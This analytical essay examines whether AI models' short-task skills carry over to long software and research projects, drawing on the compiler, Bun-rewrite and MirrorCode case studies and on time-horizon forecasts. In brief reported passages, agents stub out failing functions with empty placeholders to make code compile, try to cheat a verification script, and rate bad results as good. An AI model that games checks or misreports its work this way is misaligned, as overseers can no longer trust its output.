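METR's suite has few very long tasks, so most evidence about them comes from individual software projects and one newer benchmark. In 2026 language models wrote programs that would probably have taken people weeks or months to write. In nearly all of these projects, a program could check the work, and the work could be split across many short sessions. If those two conditions helped a lot, the projects are weaker evidence about long tasks in general.

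### Two very large projects at Redwood Research

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, discusses software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results a computer can check quickly and cheaply. It mainly covers tasks that need no ideas beyond what is already on the internet.

The author gave models two software projects that he thought would each take 3 to 30 person-years. The models worked inside an orchestrator he had written, a program that divides a job among many runs of a model. He first spent one or two hours writing guidance, much of it reusable, on what to aim for, which measurements to use and which tools to build on. He also had to remind the models of their priorities, tell them to continue when they stopped too early, and ask them to tidy their code.

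He estimates that the models did 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project they matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but their version had bugs and lacked features. In the other project they seemed likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. The code quality was low. Twelve months of work would be only a third of even a three-year project, so the models contributed a lot but did not finish either product. He did not say what the projects were, so nobody else can check his estimates. He did get similar results when he varied the prompts and the orchestrator's settings.

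### A missed expectation

The author estimated from these runs and other people's demonstrations that on 1 March 2026 the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between one month and several years on such tasks. This assumes that running a model may cost about as much as paying a person for the same work. He thought the 90% horizon was much shorter. He predicted that at the end of 2026 the 50% horizon would be years to decades, but the 90% horizon would be only hours or days.

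He had expected the 50% horizon on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite. He now puts it at about 20 times, and thinks a factor well above 100 is plausible. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, at about 12 hours.

| Multiple of METR's horizon | Resulting horizon | In 40-hour working weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 4, as he had expected | 48 hours | Just over 1 |
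| 20, his new estimate | 240 hours | 6 |
| 100, which he finds plausible | 1,200 hours | 30 |

His expectation was therefore too low by a factor of five, or 2.3 doublings. He estimates that METR's horizon doubled about every three and a half months in 2025, so the difference equals about eight months of progress.

Few people in this debate have said by how much their expectations were wrong. The commenter who in 2022 wanted to see more generalisation than expected had no figure to compare results with. The Redwood author had a figure, and he says his earlier published predictions make the error clear. He also raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

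However, both multiples are one person's judgements, not results from running models on a fixed set of tasks. They also compare two kinds of task, whereas a test of length transfer would compare a model's performance on long tasks with its performance at the lengths it had trained on. Neither the view that skill transfers to longer tasks with little extra training nor the view that models need long-task training implied that the multiple should be 4, so the forecasting error shows that a well-informed forecaster underestimated models on this kind of work. It favours the first view only if the models had little training on projects of that size.

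The horizon also depends on the kind of work. The author thinks it is a third to a half as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies as on METR's suite. He estimates that the same model could have a horizon of four to six hours on those tasks and six weeks on easily checked software.

### A C compiler and a new version of Bun

One of the demonstrations that influenced him was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the programming language C. Each copy chose a small task, claimed it by writing a text file, did the work and merged it with the other copies' work. A new session then started, with only the files to work from. Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and on making their results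 easy for the model to use.

The copies wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of most standard test suites. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't build any large real program.

The compiler still had serious faults. The code it produced ran less efficiently than code from GCC, the standard free compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. It also had to call GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Carlini tried hard to remove such limitations but mostly failed, because new features and fixes often broke something that had worked.

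*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a larger project. Claude translated Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. It translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. At the peak, about 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 worked at once. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

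Sumner spent three hours with Claude drawing up rules for translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried them on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections. The translated code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies divided up and worked through before turning to the failing tests.

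He also had to intervene. Early on, copies working in the same folder undid one another's changes. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty placeholders. In both cases he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that did not depend on Zig. The finished translation passed the whole suite on every supported platform. Users and developers still found 19 faults that the old version did not have, most of them caused by code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. All 19 have since been fixed.

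Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the result. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the new version works in practice. He looked inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found a Bun version number newer than any full release.

### MirrorCode

The Redwood author also mentioned forthcoming results from METR and Epoch AI. Rein (2026) announced the first findings for METR in April, in *MirrorCode*, and a full benchmark of 25 programs followed in June. In each task, the model can run an existing program but can't see its source code, and has to write a new program that produces exactly the same output. It gets the documentation and some test cases. On average, 34% of the tests stay hidden until the end, so a model can't succeed by memorising the visible answers.

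Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, but did not time anyone. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests.

According to Clark's *Import AI 466* (2026), models perfectly reproduced 17 of the 25 programs at least once. They had the most trouble with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also struggled with a mathematics package and an email-authentication library. Opus 4.7 scored 56% overall, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Clark quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

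These programs are open source, so the originals may have been in the models' pretraining data. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found no sign of it in several programs that models reproduced, but did find signs of it in some that they failed to reproduce. This suggests that memorisation was not the main cause of success, though it may have helped.

MirrorCode is better evidence than the compiler or Bun that a model can organise a long job itself. Epoch AI used a simple harness with a command line, a text editor, a tool for running the visible tests, and automatic summaries when the context filled up. Nobody divided the work in advance, and one run lasted 19 days without human help.

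But the benchmark covers an unusually favourable kind of task. In a discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post that criticises METR's shortage of long tasks, a METR employee wrote that MirrorCode was less representative of METR's existing suite than hoped. Models also seemed to have solved part of MirrorCode while it was still in development.

### Why each doubling might be easier than the last

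The Redwood author thinks that horizons on easily checked software are already growing faster than exponentially. He expects each doubling to take less time than the one before, because a model that can notice and repair all its mistakes has no limit on how long it can work.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a language model makes one serious mistake per ten hours of human-equivalent work and repairs a share r of its mistakes, and that any unrepaired mistake ruins the project. Then

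50% horizon = ln 2 / (0.1 × (1 − r)) hours

| Share of mistakes repaired | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 hours |
| 95% | 139 hours |
| 97.5% | 277 hours |
| 98.75% | 555 hours |

If r rises by one percentage point a month from 90%, the model's horizon doubles in the first five months, doubles again in the next two and a half, and doubles a third time about five weeks later. After ten months r reaches 100%, so the model repairs every error and its horizon is infinite.

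The conclusion depends on how r, the share of mistakes that models repair, improves. If progress instead halves the share left unrepaired every five months, the horizon doubles every five months indefinitely, which is ordinary exponential growth. The argument therefore holds only if models can reach a level of ability at which they repair all, or nearly all, of their mistakes. This is most plausible for easily checked software, because a failing test exposes the mistake.

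The author's own figures for reliability make this less persuasive. If failures came at a constant rate, the 90% horizon would be about 15% of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours (one working year) would then complete tasks of about 300 hours 90% of the time, but he expects the 90% horizon to be hours or days. He explains that success depends mostly on which task a model gets and much less on chance mistakes. Getting better at fixing mistakes would help little on tasks that require an ability the model lacks.

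Carlini's compiler also reached a point where further work could be expected to break about as much as it improved, even with good tests. A few impressive projects from one season can't establish the shape of a growth curve. The claim that doublings are getting faster rests mainly on the author's impression of how quickly models improved.

### Training, tests and division of labour

Models could be unusually good at these projects for three reasons. Developers may train them heavily on such work. Tests may let a model treat one long task as thousands of short cycles of trial and correction. Or the work may divide into parts that don't require understanding the whole. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions about how models will do on other long tasks.

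| Explanation | Long tasks that are hard to check | Long tasks that are hard to divide |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train on such tasks | Poor results, because no program can grade the practice | Good results if a program can grade the finished work |
| Tests create short cycles | Poor results | Good results if tests show what to fix next |
| The work divides into parts | Good results if each part makes sense by itself | Poor results, even with excellent tests |

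Developers almost certainly train models on programming tasks that a program can grade, but they are unlikely to have trained them on many projects of this size. A thousand practice runs as expensive as the Bun translation would cost $165 million at list prices, and each would take 11 days. The Redwood author also doubts that developers can generally afford reinforcement learning at the scale at which people use the models, though he thinks skill may transfer fairly easily from cheaper tasks. Training on shorter programming tasks probably explains part of the success, but models would still have to extend what they learned from those tasks to projects that take people months.

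Tests are one possible explanation. The author distinguishes tasks that a model can check while it works from tasks that developers can grade in training but the model can't check for itself. If training were the main explanation, models should do about equally well on both. He has the impression that they do far better on tasks they can check, and that this gap is much larger than the one between tasks only developers can grade and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. This favours tests over training as the explanation, although he gives no measurements.

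An attempt to reconstruct the source code of a 2009 video game shows how much an objective test can matter. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, the developer Maurice Heumann started with three agents writing code and one reviewing it. The code they wrote in the first month was easy to read but did the wrong things, and the reviewer approved it because the reviewer had no objective standard. Trying to fix that code took longer than starting again would have. Heumann then added a script that compared each rebuilt function with the original game, byte by byte. After three months the agents had rebuilt 99% of the functions, and 83% matched.

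Dividing the work was evidently not enough. The comparison is not a clean experiment, because Heumann also used more agents and several models, and removed code comments that had misled the reviewer. The agents also tried to cheat the new check until he closed its loopholes.

The third explanation comes from a commenter on the Redwood post, who proposed a different definition of the horizon. Suppose an unlimited supply of people work on the project in turn, each for only T hours. The horizon is the shortest T at which they could still finish. To reproduce an existing program, each newcomer could pick one failing test, see what the original does, write the missing part and check that nothing else broke. A project of several months might therefore need a horizon of only a few days or a week.

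The commenter predicted that such a team would write code that was hard to maintain and make many mistakes in areas the tests didn't cover. That is roughly what happened in these projects. The Redwood author broadly agreed, and thought the horizon under this definition was reasonably likely to be a few days. He added that a model with such a horizon could still be very useful, and that models may become better than people at working this way because they absorb written notes quickly.

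Carlini's figures fit this account. His copies of Claude wrote 140 million tokens in nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 70,000 tokens per session. Even if all 16 copies ran day and night, sessions averaged less than three hours. Research teams have published training runs with attempts of about that length, so no session needed to be much longer than what Claude plausibly practiced in training. The million-move puzzle solution is an extreme case of dividing a long task into short ones.

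Carlini's copies stopped making progress when the work could no longer be divided among them. Once the compiler passed 99% of its tests, he set the copies to build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Every copy ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. They made progress again only after he used GCC to compile most of the files and left each copy a different set of the remaining files to work on. There had been a clear test of success throughout, so having one was not enough either. The failure shows that 16 copies got in each other's way, but not that one copy working alone would never have finished.

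The division of the work matters most for the two views, because it made these projects close to a series of short tasks. They are good evidence that models skilled at short tasks can produce software that would take people months, when tests and files carry the necessary information from one session to the next. They are much weaker evidence about projects in which somebody has to keep the whole design in mind for months.

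### Research tasks and judgement

The Redwood author also tried his orchestrator on a hard problem in AI research and development whose results could be checked easily and with few resources. The models had to improve something that people had already optimised well. He estimates they made a few days' to a little over a week's progress, compared with 3 to 12 months on the software projects.

Good tests were available here too, so tests alone can't explain the success on software. The models were poor at finding promising ideas, choosing among them and deciding how much effort to put into each. They made many small adjustments and spent a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish. This resembles the poor management of time and resources that a METR researcher listed as a possible cause of failure on long tasks.

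On fairly simple AI safety research projects, the models completed pieces of work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Their main weakness was again judgement, since they made bad choices or rated results as good when they weren't. The author often compensated by having them do the work far more thoroughly than a person would.

The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects by OpenAI and academic partners, mostly in biology. Agents finished well-defined rewrites quickly, and one new program ran more than 60 times faster than the tools it replaced. But the agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct. Chris Lattner, an expert on compilers, reviewed Carlini's compiler and was generally impressed. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) concludes from Lattner's review that design and stewardship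 become more important as models automate the writing of code.

A model's measured horizon can be shorter when its work is scored by people rather than automatic tests, even on the same tasks. In a METR study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when scored by automatic tests and about 8 minutes when scored by software maintainers, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The maintainers rejected some of the code for its style and some because it had not fixed the problem.

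Models show poor judgement even on problems that take people less than an hour, so task length can't be the only cause. The Redwood author thinks judgement improves mainly through pretraining or through reinforcement learning in the same field, and that it carries over poorly between fields. If he is right, models need training on more kinds of work, and much of that training could use short tasks.

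## How to test for more generalisation than expected

The commenter who in 2022 proposed looking for more generalisation than expected did not say what to measure, what to compare it with, or how large a surplus should change anyone's mind. These choices can reverse the conclusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model trains only on tasks of up to 10 steps, then solves 95% of 10-step tasks, 60% of 40-step tasks and 50% of 50-step tasks. Solving half of the tasks that are five times as long as any it trained on could be taken as evidence that skill at short tasks transfers easily to long ones. But the model generalised worse than expected if the baseline is that each block of 10 steps succeeds independently 95% of the time, which would give 81% on 40-step tasks and 50% only at about 135 steps.

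The table compares four possible measures. L is the length of a task, S(n) is the success rate on tasks of n steps, and p is the accuracy per step.

| Measure | Formula | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length ratio: longest task solved half the time, divided by longest trained on | L₅₀ / L_train | Training lengths, and success rates at several greater lengths | Depends on the unit of length and on the harness |
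| Success compared with the compounding baseline | S(n) / pⁿ | Accuracy per step, and success on long tasks | Small errors in p become large ones |
| Long-task data that short-task training replaces | D_T = D_alone − D_F, the data needed without short-task training minus the data needed with it | Models with and without short-task training, each given various amounts of long-task data | A model without short-task training may never learn the long task |
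| Length exponent b | M = c × L^b, where M is the extra long-task training needed | The extra training needed at several lengths | Needs a wide range of lengths |

### How far beyond its training length a model can go

The length ratio is the easiest of these to calculate, but a ratio above 1 is not yet a surplus. If errors are independent and a model solves a share q of the tasks at its training length, the ratio should already be

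expected ratio = ln 0.5 / ln q

This gives 1.9 for a model that solves 70% of tasks at its training length and 13.5 for one that solves 95%. Two models with the same ratio can therefore differ greatly in how well they generalise.

Measuring task length in steps, tokens or minutes can also give different ratios for the same model. Wang and colleagues, in their study of dependable agents, call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from problems over repeated interactions. A fair test would extend these dependencies rather than pad the task with irrelevant text, which makes it longer only in tokens.

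The harness can raise the ratio too. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes training models inside harnesses that can hand parts of a job to sub-agents. In one retrieval test, the training texts were 32,000 to 64,000 tokens long and the test texts were 2 to 4 million, or 64 times as long. If each sub-agent reads only a short piece, the whole system can have a ratio of 64 even though no single call to the model handles a longer input than in training. The small table-processing model that trained on four-step tasks had a ratio below 2 when the researchers showed it every table, and above 4 when they showed it only the one it needed.

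The ratio may also change abruptly with the training length, so a ratio measured at one length could be a poor guide to the ratio at another. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies a simplified transformer that learns a rule from strings of symbols. It proves that there is a threshold length, which depends on the rule and the size of the network. If the training strings are shorter than the threshold, nothing guarantees that the network will handle longer ones, because two different rules can agree on every short string. If the training strings are long and numerous enough, the network's error stays low on strings of any greater length.

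### How success compares with the compounding baseline

The compounding baseline corrects for accuracy on short tasks, but researchers have to measure that accuracy very precisely. An accuracy of 98.5% per step predicts 22% success on 100-step tasks, 99% predicts 37%, and 99.5% predicts 61%. Even with 1,000 single-step trials, a measured accuracy of 99% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.6 percentage points, which covers nearly the whole range from 98.5% to 99.5%.

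*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports success rates for embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in an environment, at four increasing lengths. The GPT-5 models' success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. Under the baseline, a fall from 93% to 41% means the tasks became about 12 times as long. But all these rates are multiples of 1/27, which suggests only 27 runs at each length, and 25 successes in 27 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 77% to 98%. Across that range, the same fall would mean the tasks became anywhere from about 3 to more than 40 times as long. If the second set of tasks was ten times as long as the first, we couldn't tell from these results whether the models did better or worse than the baseline.

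A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also raise a model's score above the baseline. Researchers can reduce this problem by calculating a baseline for each task and averaging the results, though they need many trials of every task to do so. They also need to know how long the training tasks were.

### How much long-task data short tasks replace

A 2021 study by OpenAI researchers suggests a way to measure transfer in units of data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models only on code in the programming language Python, and others first on English text and then on Python. For each model that had read text first, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to predict Python equally well without the text. They called this the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it followed

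D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k was about 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

In one example, a model with 40 million parameters was pre-trained on text and then fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. The pre-training helped as much as about 1,000 times that much Python would have. (The fitted formula gives about 470 times, so it is only a rough guide here.) This multiplier shrinks as the amount of real Python grows, falling by a factor of 6.6 with ten times as much. When there was a great deal of Python, small models pre-trained on text did worse than those trained only on Python.

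To apply this to length, researchers would replace the text with short tasks and the Python with long ones. D_T would then be the amount of long-task practice that short-task training saved. This should be nearly all of the practice needed if skill transfers easily from short tasks to long ones, but most of the practice should still be necessary if long tasks require their own training. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds a way to estimate the greatest benefit that any amount of pretraining could give. The same method could show whether enough training on short tasks would make training on long ones unnecessary.

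The comparison is misleading if a model without short-task training can't learn the long task at all. If it is rewarded only for complete success, it may never succeed once, and D_T would then be infinite. This would show only that the comparison model had no successes to learn from, though it could be mistaken for overwhelming evidence that short-task skill transfers with little long-task training. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports a milder case, in which transformers learned to follow chains of up to five links, and adding simpler examples to the training data improved their accuracy on the hardest ones. Researchers can avoid infinite values by comparing models given a little short-task training, rather than none, with models given a lot.

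Researchers also have to decide what counts as a unit of data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a model trained on long attempts at command-line jobs. It scored 3 percentage points higher than another model built on the same base model, with fewer than a tenth as many training attempts. But long attempts contain more tokens, and the two training sets probably differed in quality as well as length, so the result doesn't show that training on long attempts reduces the data needed tenfold.

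The exchange rate between short and long examples can also vary enormously. In the theory of Henry and colleagues, the error on long strings is at most

constant / (N × a)

where N is the number of training strings and a is a lower bound on the chance that a random string is informative. For an alphabet of two symbols and a threshold of 10, a is 1/1,024 for strings of length 10, 59% for length 20 and almost 100% for length 40. Going from length 10 to length 20 therefore cuts the number of strings needed for the same guarantee about 600-fold. Going from 20 to 40 cuts it by only 41%, so the total amount of text rises by 18%. One research team might find that a long example is worth hundreds of short ones, and another, working with slightly longer examples, might find almost no advantage.

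### How the extra training grows with length

The fourth measure comes closest to what the two views disagree about. Take a model that is already good at short tasks, and let M be the extra long-task training, counted in steps, that it needs to reach a fixed success rate at length L. Then

M = c × L^b

and from measurements at two lengths,

b = ln(M₂ / M₁) / ln(L₂ / L₁)

If b is 0, the model needs the same amount of extra training at every length, which is roughly what we would expect if skill at short tasks transfers to long ones with little extra training. If b is 1, the amount grows in proportion to length, as the long-training view predicts. For example, a model that needs 1,000 extra steps at length 10 and 3,200 at length 100 has a b of about 0.5. Cotra's horizons range from one second to 32 years, a factor of a billion. Over that range, the extra training would grow a billionfold with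 b = 1, about 32,000-fold with b = 0.5 and only 63-fold with b = 0.2.

Expected and observed generalisation have to be measured in the same units. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) disproved a conjecture that the number of episodes needed must grow as some power of the horizon, which is the number of steps per episode. For tasks with few enough situations to list in a table, the number of episodes need only grow with the logarithm of the horizon. That is an exponent close to 0 in episodes, but close to 1 in steps, because each episode also gets longer.

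Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured a related exponent. They gave models a set of facts and rules, asked which of several statements followed, and varied the depth of the proof required. The number of reinforcement-learning updates needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of that depth. The exponent was 1.05 when the rules used only "if" and "then", and rose to 2.60 as the researchers added "and", "not", "or" and "for all". Doubling the depth therefore roughly doubled the training needed for the simplest rules and multiplied it by about six for the most complex.

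These exponents cover all the training at a given depth, including whatever a model needed to learn the rules. They don't show how much more training a model needs once it has mastered shallower proofs, so they are weaker evidence than they seem against the view that short-task skill extends to long tasks with little extra training. Training on a well-designed sequence of problems also made learning substantially more efficient. A deeper proof may involve many more facts, so depth isn't a pure measure of length.

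A fixed training requirement can distort b in the opposite direction. In the digit experiment by Hilton and colleagues, the training needed was a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. With the invented figures used earlier to illustrate that formula, b would appear to be 0.15 between horizons of 1 and 100, and 0.85 between 100 and 10,000. Someone who tested only short horizons would conclude that length hardly matters. Researchers therefore have to subtract the training needed to learn the short task before they calculate b. Hilton and colleagues also found that their fitted exponents depended on which period of training they used, and they advise against relying on the precise values.

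### A worked example

Suppose each side has written down its prediction for b as a bell curve. Supporters of the easy-transfer view expect 0.2, and supporters of the long-training view expect 1.0. Both curves have a standard deviation σ of 0.3, so each side gives b about a two-in-three chance of falling within 0.3 of the value it expects. An experiment then finds b = 0.5.

The likelihood ratio is the height of the first curve at 0.5 divided by the height of the second:

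likelihood ratio = exp( [(b − 1.0)² − (b − 0.2)²] / (2σ²) )

= exp( (0.25 − 0.09) / 0.18 ) = 2.4

The result favours cheap transfer by 2.4 to 1. Someone who started at even odds should now give that view a probability of 71%.

If both sides had been less sure of their predictions, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the ratio would have been about 1.25 and the probability 56%. The vaguer predictions make the result nearly worthless as evidence, even though the central predictions and the experiment are the same.

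| Observed b | Likelihood ratio for cheap transfer, σ = 0.3 | Likelihood ratio for cheap transfer, σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 35 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.4 |

The same calculation shows how large a surplus has to be. Moving someone from even odds to 90% confidence that transfer takes little extra training requires a likelihood ratio of 9. With the sharper predictions, any b below about 0.35 is enough. With the vaguer ones, b would have to be about −0.4, meaning that longer tasks needed less extra training than shorter ones. No plausible result of this experiment would therefore convince people who make predictions that vague.

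### Recorded forecasts as baselines

Nobody has recorded predictions for b, but people have recorded forecasts of METR's time horizon, which can serve as baselines.

In January 2026 the longest 50% time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. That month, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40. In February METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

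METR's 12-hour estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon was surprising because it came so early, though it was below Cotra's forecast range for the end of the year. Steady growth towards her median forecast would have given a horizon of about 6.5 hours when Opus 4.6 came out, a little over half of METR's estimate. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes 6.5. Cotra didn't take the exact figure literally. She gave more weight to Opus 4.6 having solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Her new guess for the horizon at the end of the year was over 100 hours.

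The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel about AI, asked about the 80% horizon instead. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

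That looks like a large surprise because the experts' forecast was low. Their median implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months, close to its average rate since 2019. If the 80% horizon had doubled every 89 days, as the 50% horizon had since 2024, it would have reached nearly 11 hours by the end of the year. A result can therefore beat the panel's forecast and still be below the recent trend.

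Forecasters have also both overestimated and underestimated progress. Cotra overestimated it on almost every benchmark in her predictions for 2025. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes how its author had thought that very fast progress might bring eight-hour horizons by the time GPT-5 came out. It didn't, and he cut his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. He later raised his estimate of models' horizon on easily checked software from 4 to 20 times METR's figure.

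### Why beating the trend need not show transfer

If companies spend more than expected on training with long episodes, the time horizon can beat a forecast even if the long-training view is true. The Redwood forecast gave a specific reason to think eight-hour horizons possible in 2025: companies might greatly scale up reinforcement learning. If models had reached eight hours that way, the forecast would have succeeded, but we would have learned little about how much of their skill came from short tasks.

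The horizon can also grow because very long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. Cotra argues that several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on all the earlier ones, but that a month-long project breaks down fairly easily into parts. She suggests that most software projects that take many person-months may be collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. If so, models that can reliably complete tasks of about 80 hours might be able to make continuous progress on projects of any size. She doubts this would fully work, since people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it.

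If she is even partly right, the measured horizon could jump from weeks to years while the longest indivisible task a model can do barely changes. One of her colleagues at METR proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would remove much of this effect.

A forecast would be more useful if it stated its conditions. For example, a forecaster could predict the 50% horizon of a model whose training episodes never exceeded two hours, a case where the two views imply very different predictions. Forecasting short-task ability at the same time would also help. Cotra did something close to this when she predicted a score of 169 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks. If the horizon exceeded its forecast while the index only matched its own, a general improvement in ability would be a less likely explanation, but longer training would still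 be a possible one.

### A test that could tell the views apart

To distinguish transfer from the effects of longer training, researchers have to control the training themselves. They could take an open model whose pretraining data are public and train many copies of it on one family of tasks, such as extending and repairing small programs. Some copies train only on tasks of at most 20 steps. Others get the same training plus varying amounts of practice at a single greater length of 40, 160, 640 or 2,560 steps, so that the researchers can find how much practice is needed for a 50% success rate at each length. Because any extra practice might help, control copies get the same number of extra steps on short tasks.

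The short tasks must include every operation that the long ones require. Otherwise, a failure at 640 steps might only mean that the model had never learned one of those operations. Before the long tests, the researchers should confirm that the copies are about equally accurate on single steps, which will take thousands of trials. They should also test the copies at lengths that none of them has practised, such as 320 and 1,280 steps, to see whether training at one length helps at others.

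All the copies should use the same harness, with the same tools, context limit and rules for summarising old work. Chen and colleagues note that no single component determines whether a long task succeeds. Repeating the experiment with a second harness would show whether the result depends on which harness is used.

If skill at short tasks transfers to long ones with little extra training, the copies trained only on short tasks should stay at or above the compounding baseline well beyond 20 steps, and the extra practice needed should hardly grow with length. On the long-training view, those copies should fall below the baseline, and the practice needed should grow roughly in proportion to length. Repeating the experiment with a limit of 40 or 80 steps would test for a threshold like the one in Henry and colleagues' theory. If there is one, copies trained below it would fail on longer tasks,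 and copies trained above it would succeed at every length.

The wide range of lengths is essential. Suppose the researchers can measure the extra training needed at each length only to within a factor of two. If they compare two lengths that differ by a factor of 8, the standard error of b is 0.47. If the lengths differ by a factor of 64, as 40 and 2,560 do, the standard error is 0.24. This error adds to the uncertainty in the predictions, so in the worked example with the sharper predictions, it would lower the likelihood ratio from 2.4 to 1.3 for the narrow range and 1.7 for the wide one.

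Before the experiment, both sides should write down their predictions and how uncertain they are. They should also agree on the main measure, the unit of length and the success rate that counts. Otherwise each side could later choose the measure that suits it, as anyone could with the model that had practised on 10-step tasks.

### Obstacles

Outsiders can't run this test on the strongest models, because companies don't disclose how long their training episodes are. A company could help without releasing any training data by publishing the length of its longest episode and a rough breakdown of the other lengths. Until one does, outsiders have to use open models, and they will miss the effect if skill transfers easily from short tasks to long ones only in larger models.

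Even with an open model, a limit on length is hard to enforce because the pretraining data include books, large programs and long worked solutions. Researchers could cut every document into short pieces, but this might weaken the model in other ways. Short passages can also describe long projects, so the model would still learn a lot about how such projects go.

Hernandez and colleagues faced a similar problem, because their English text might have contained some Python. Their larger models performed as if the text had included Python equal to about 0.3% of its size, so the team added that much real Python. If hidden Python had explained the earlier result, this should have doubled the effective amount of Python, but the effective amount rose 4.5-fold. They concluded that most of the original benefit had come from the English text itself. Researchers could run the same check for length by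 adding a known amount of long material to pretraining and measuring how much skill at long tasks improves.

Long tasks are also expensive. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within five percentage points either way takes about 384 runs. If each run cost as much as the Bun translation, the total would be about $63 million for one model at one task length. Having three people attempt each of 100 forty-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. Tasks that software can generate and grade are far cheaper, and nobody has to time people on them. But most of them are artificial, with clear goals and fixed rules, so even a precise value of b from them might not apply to a month of research.
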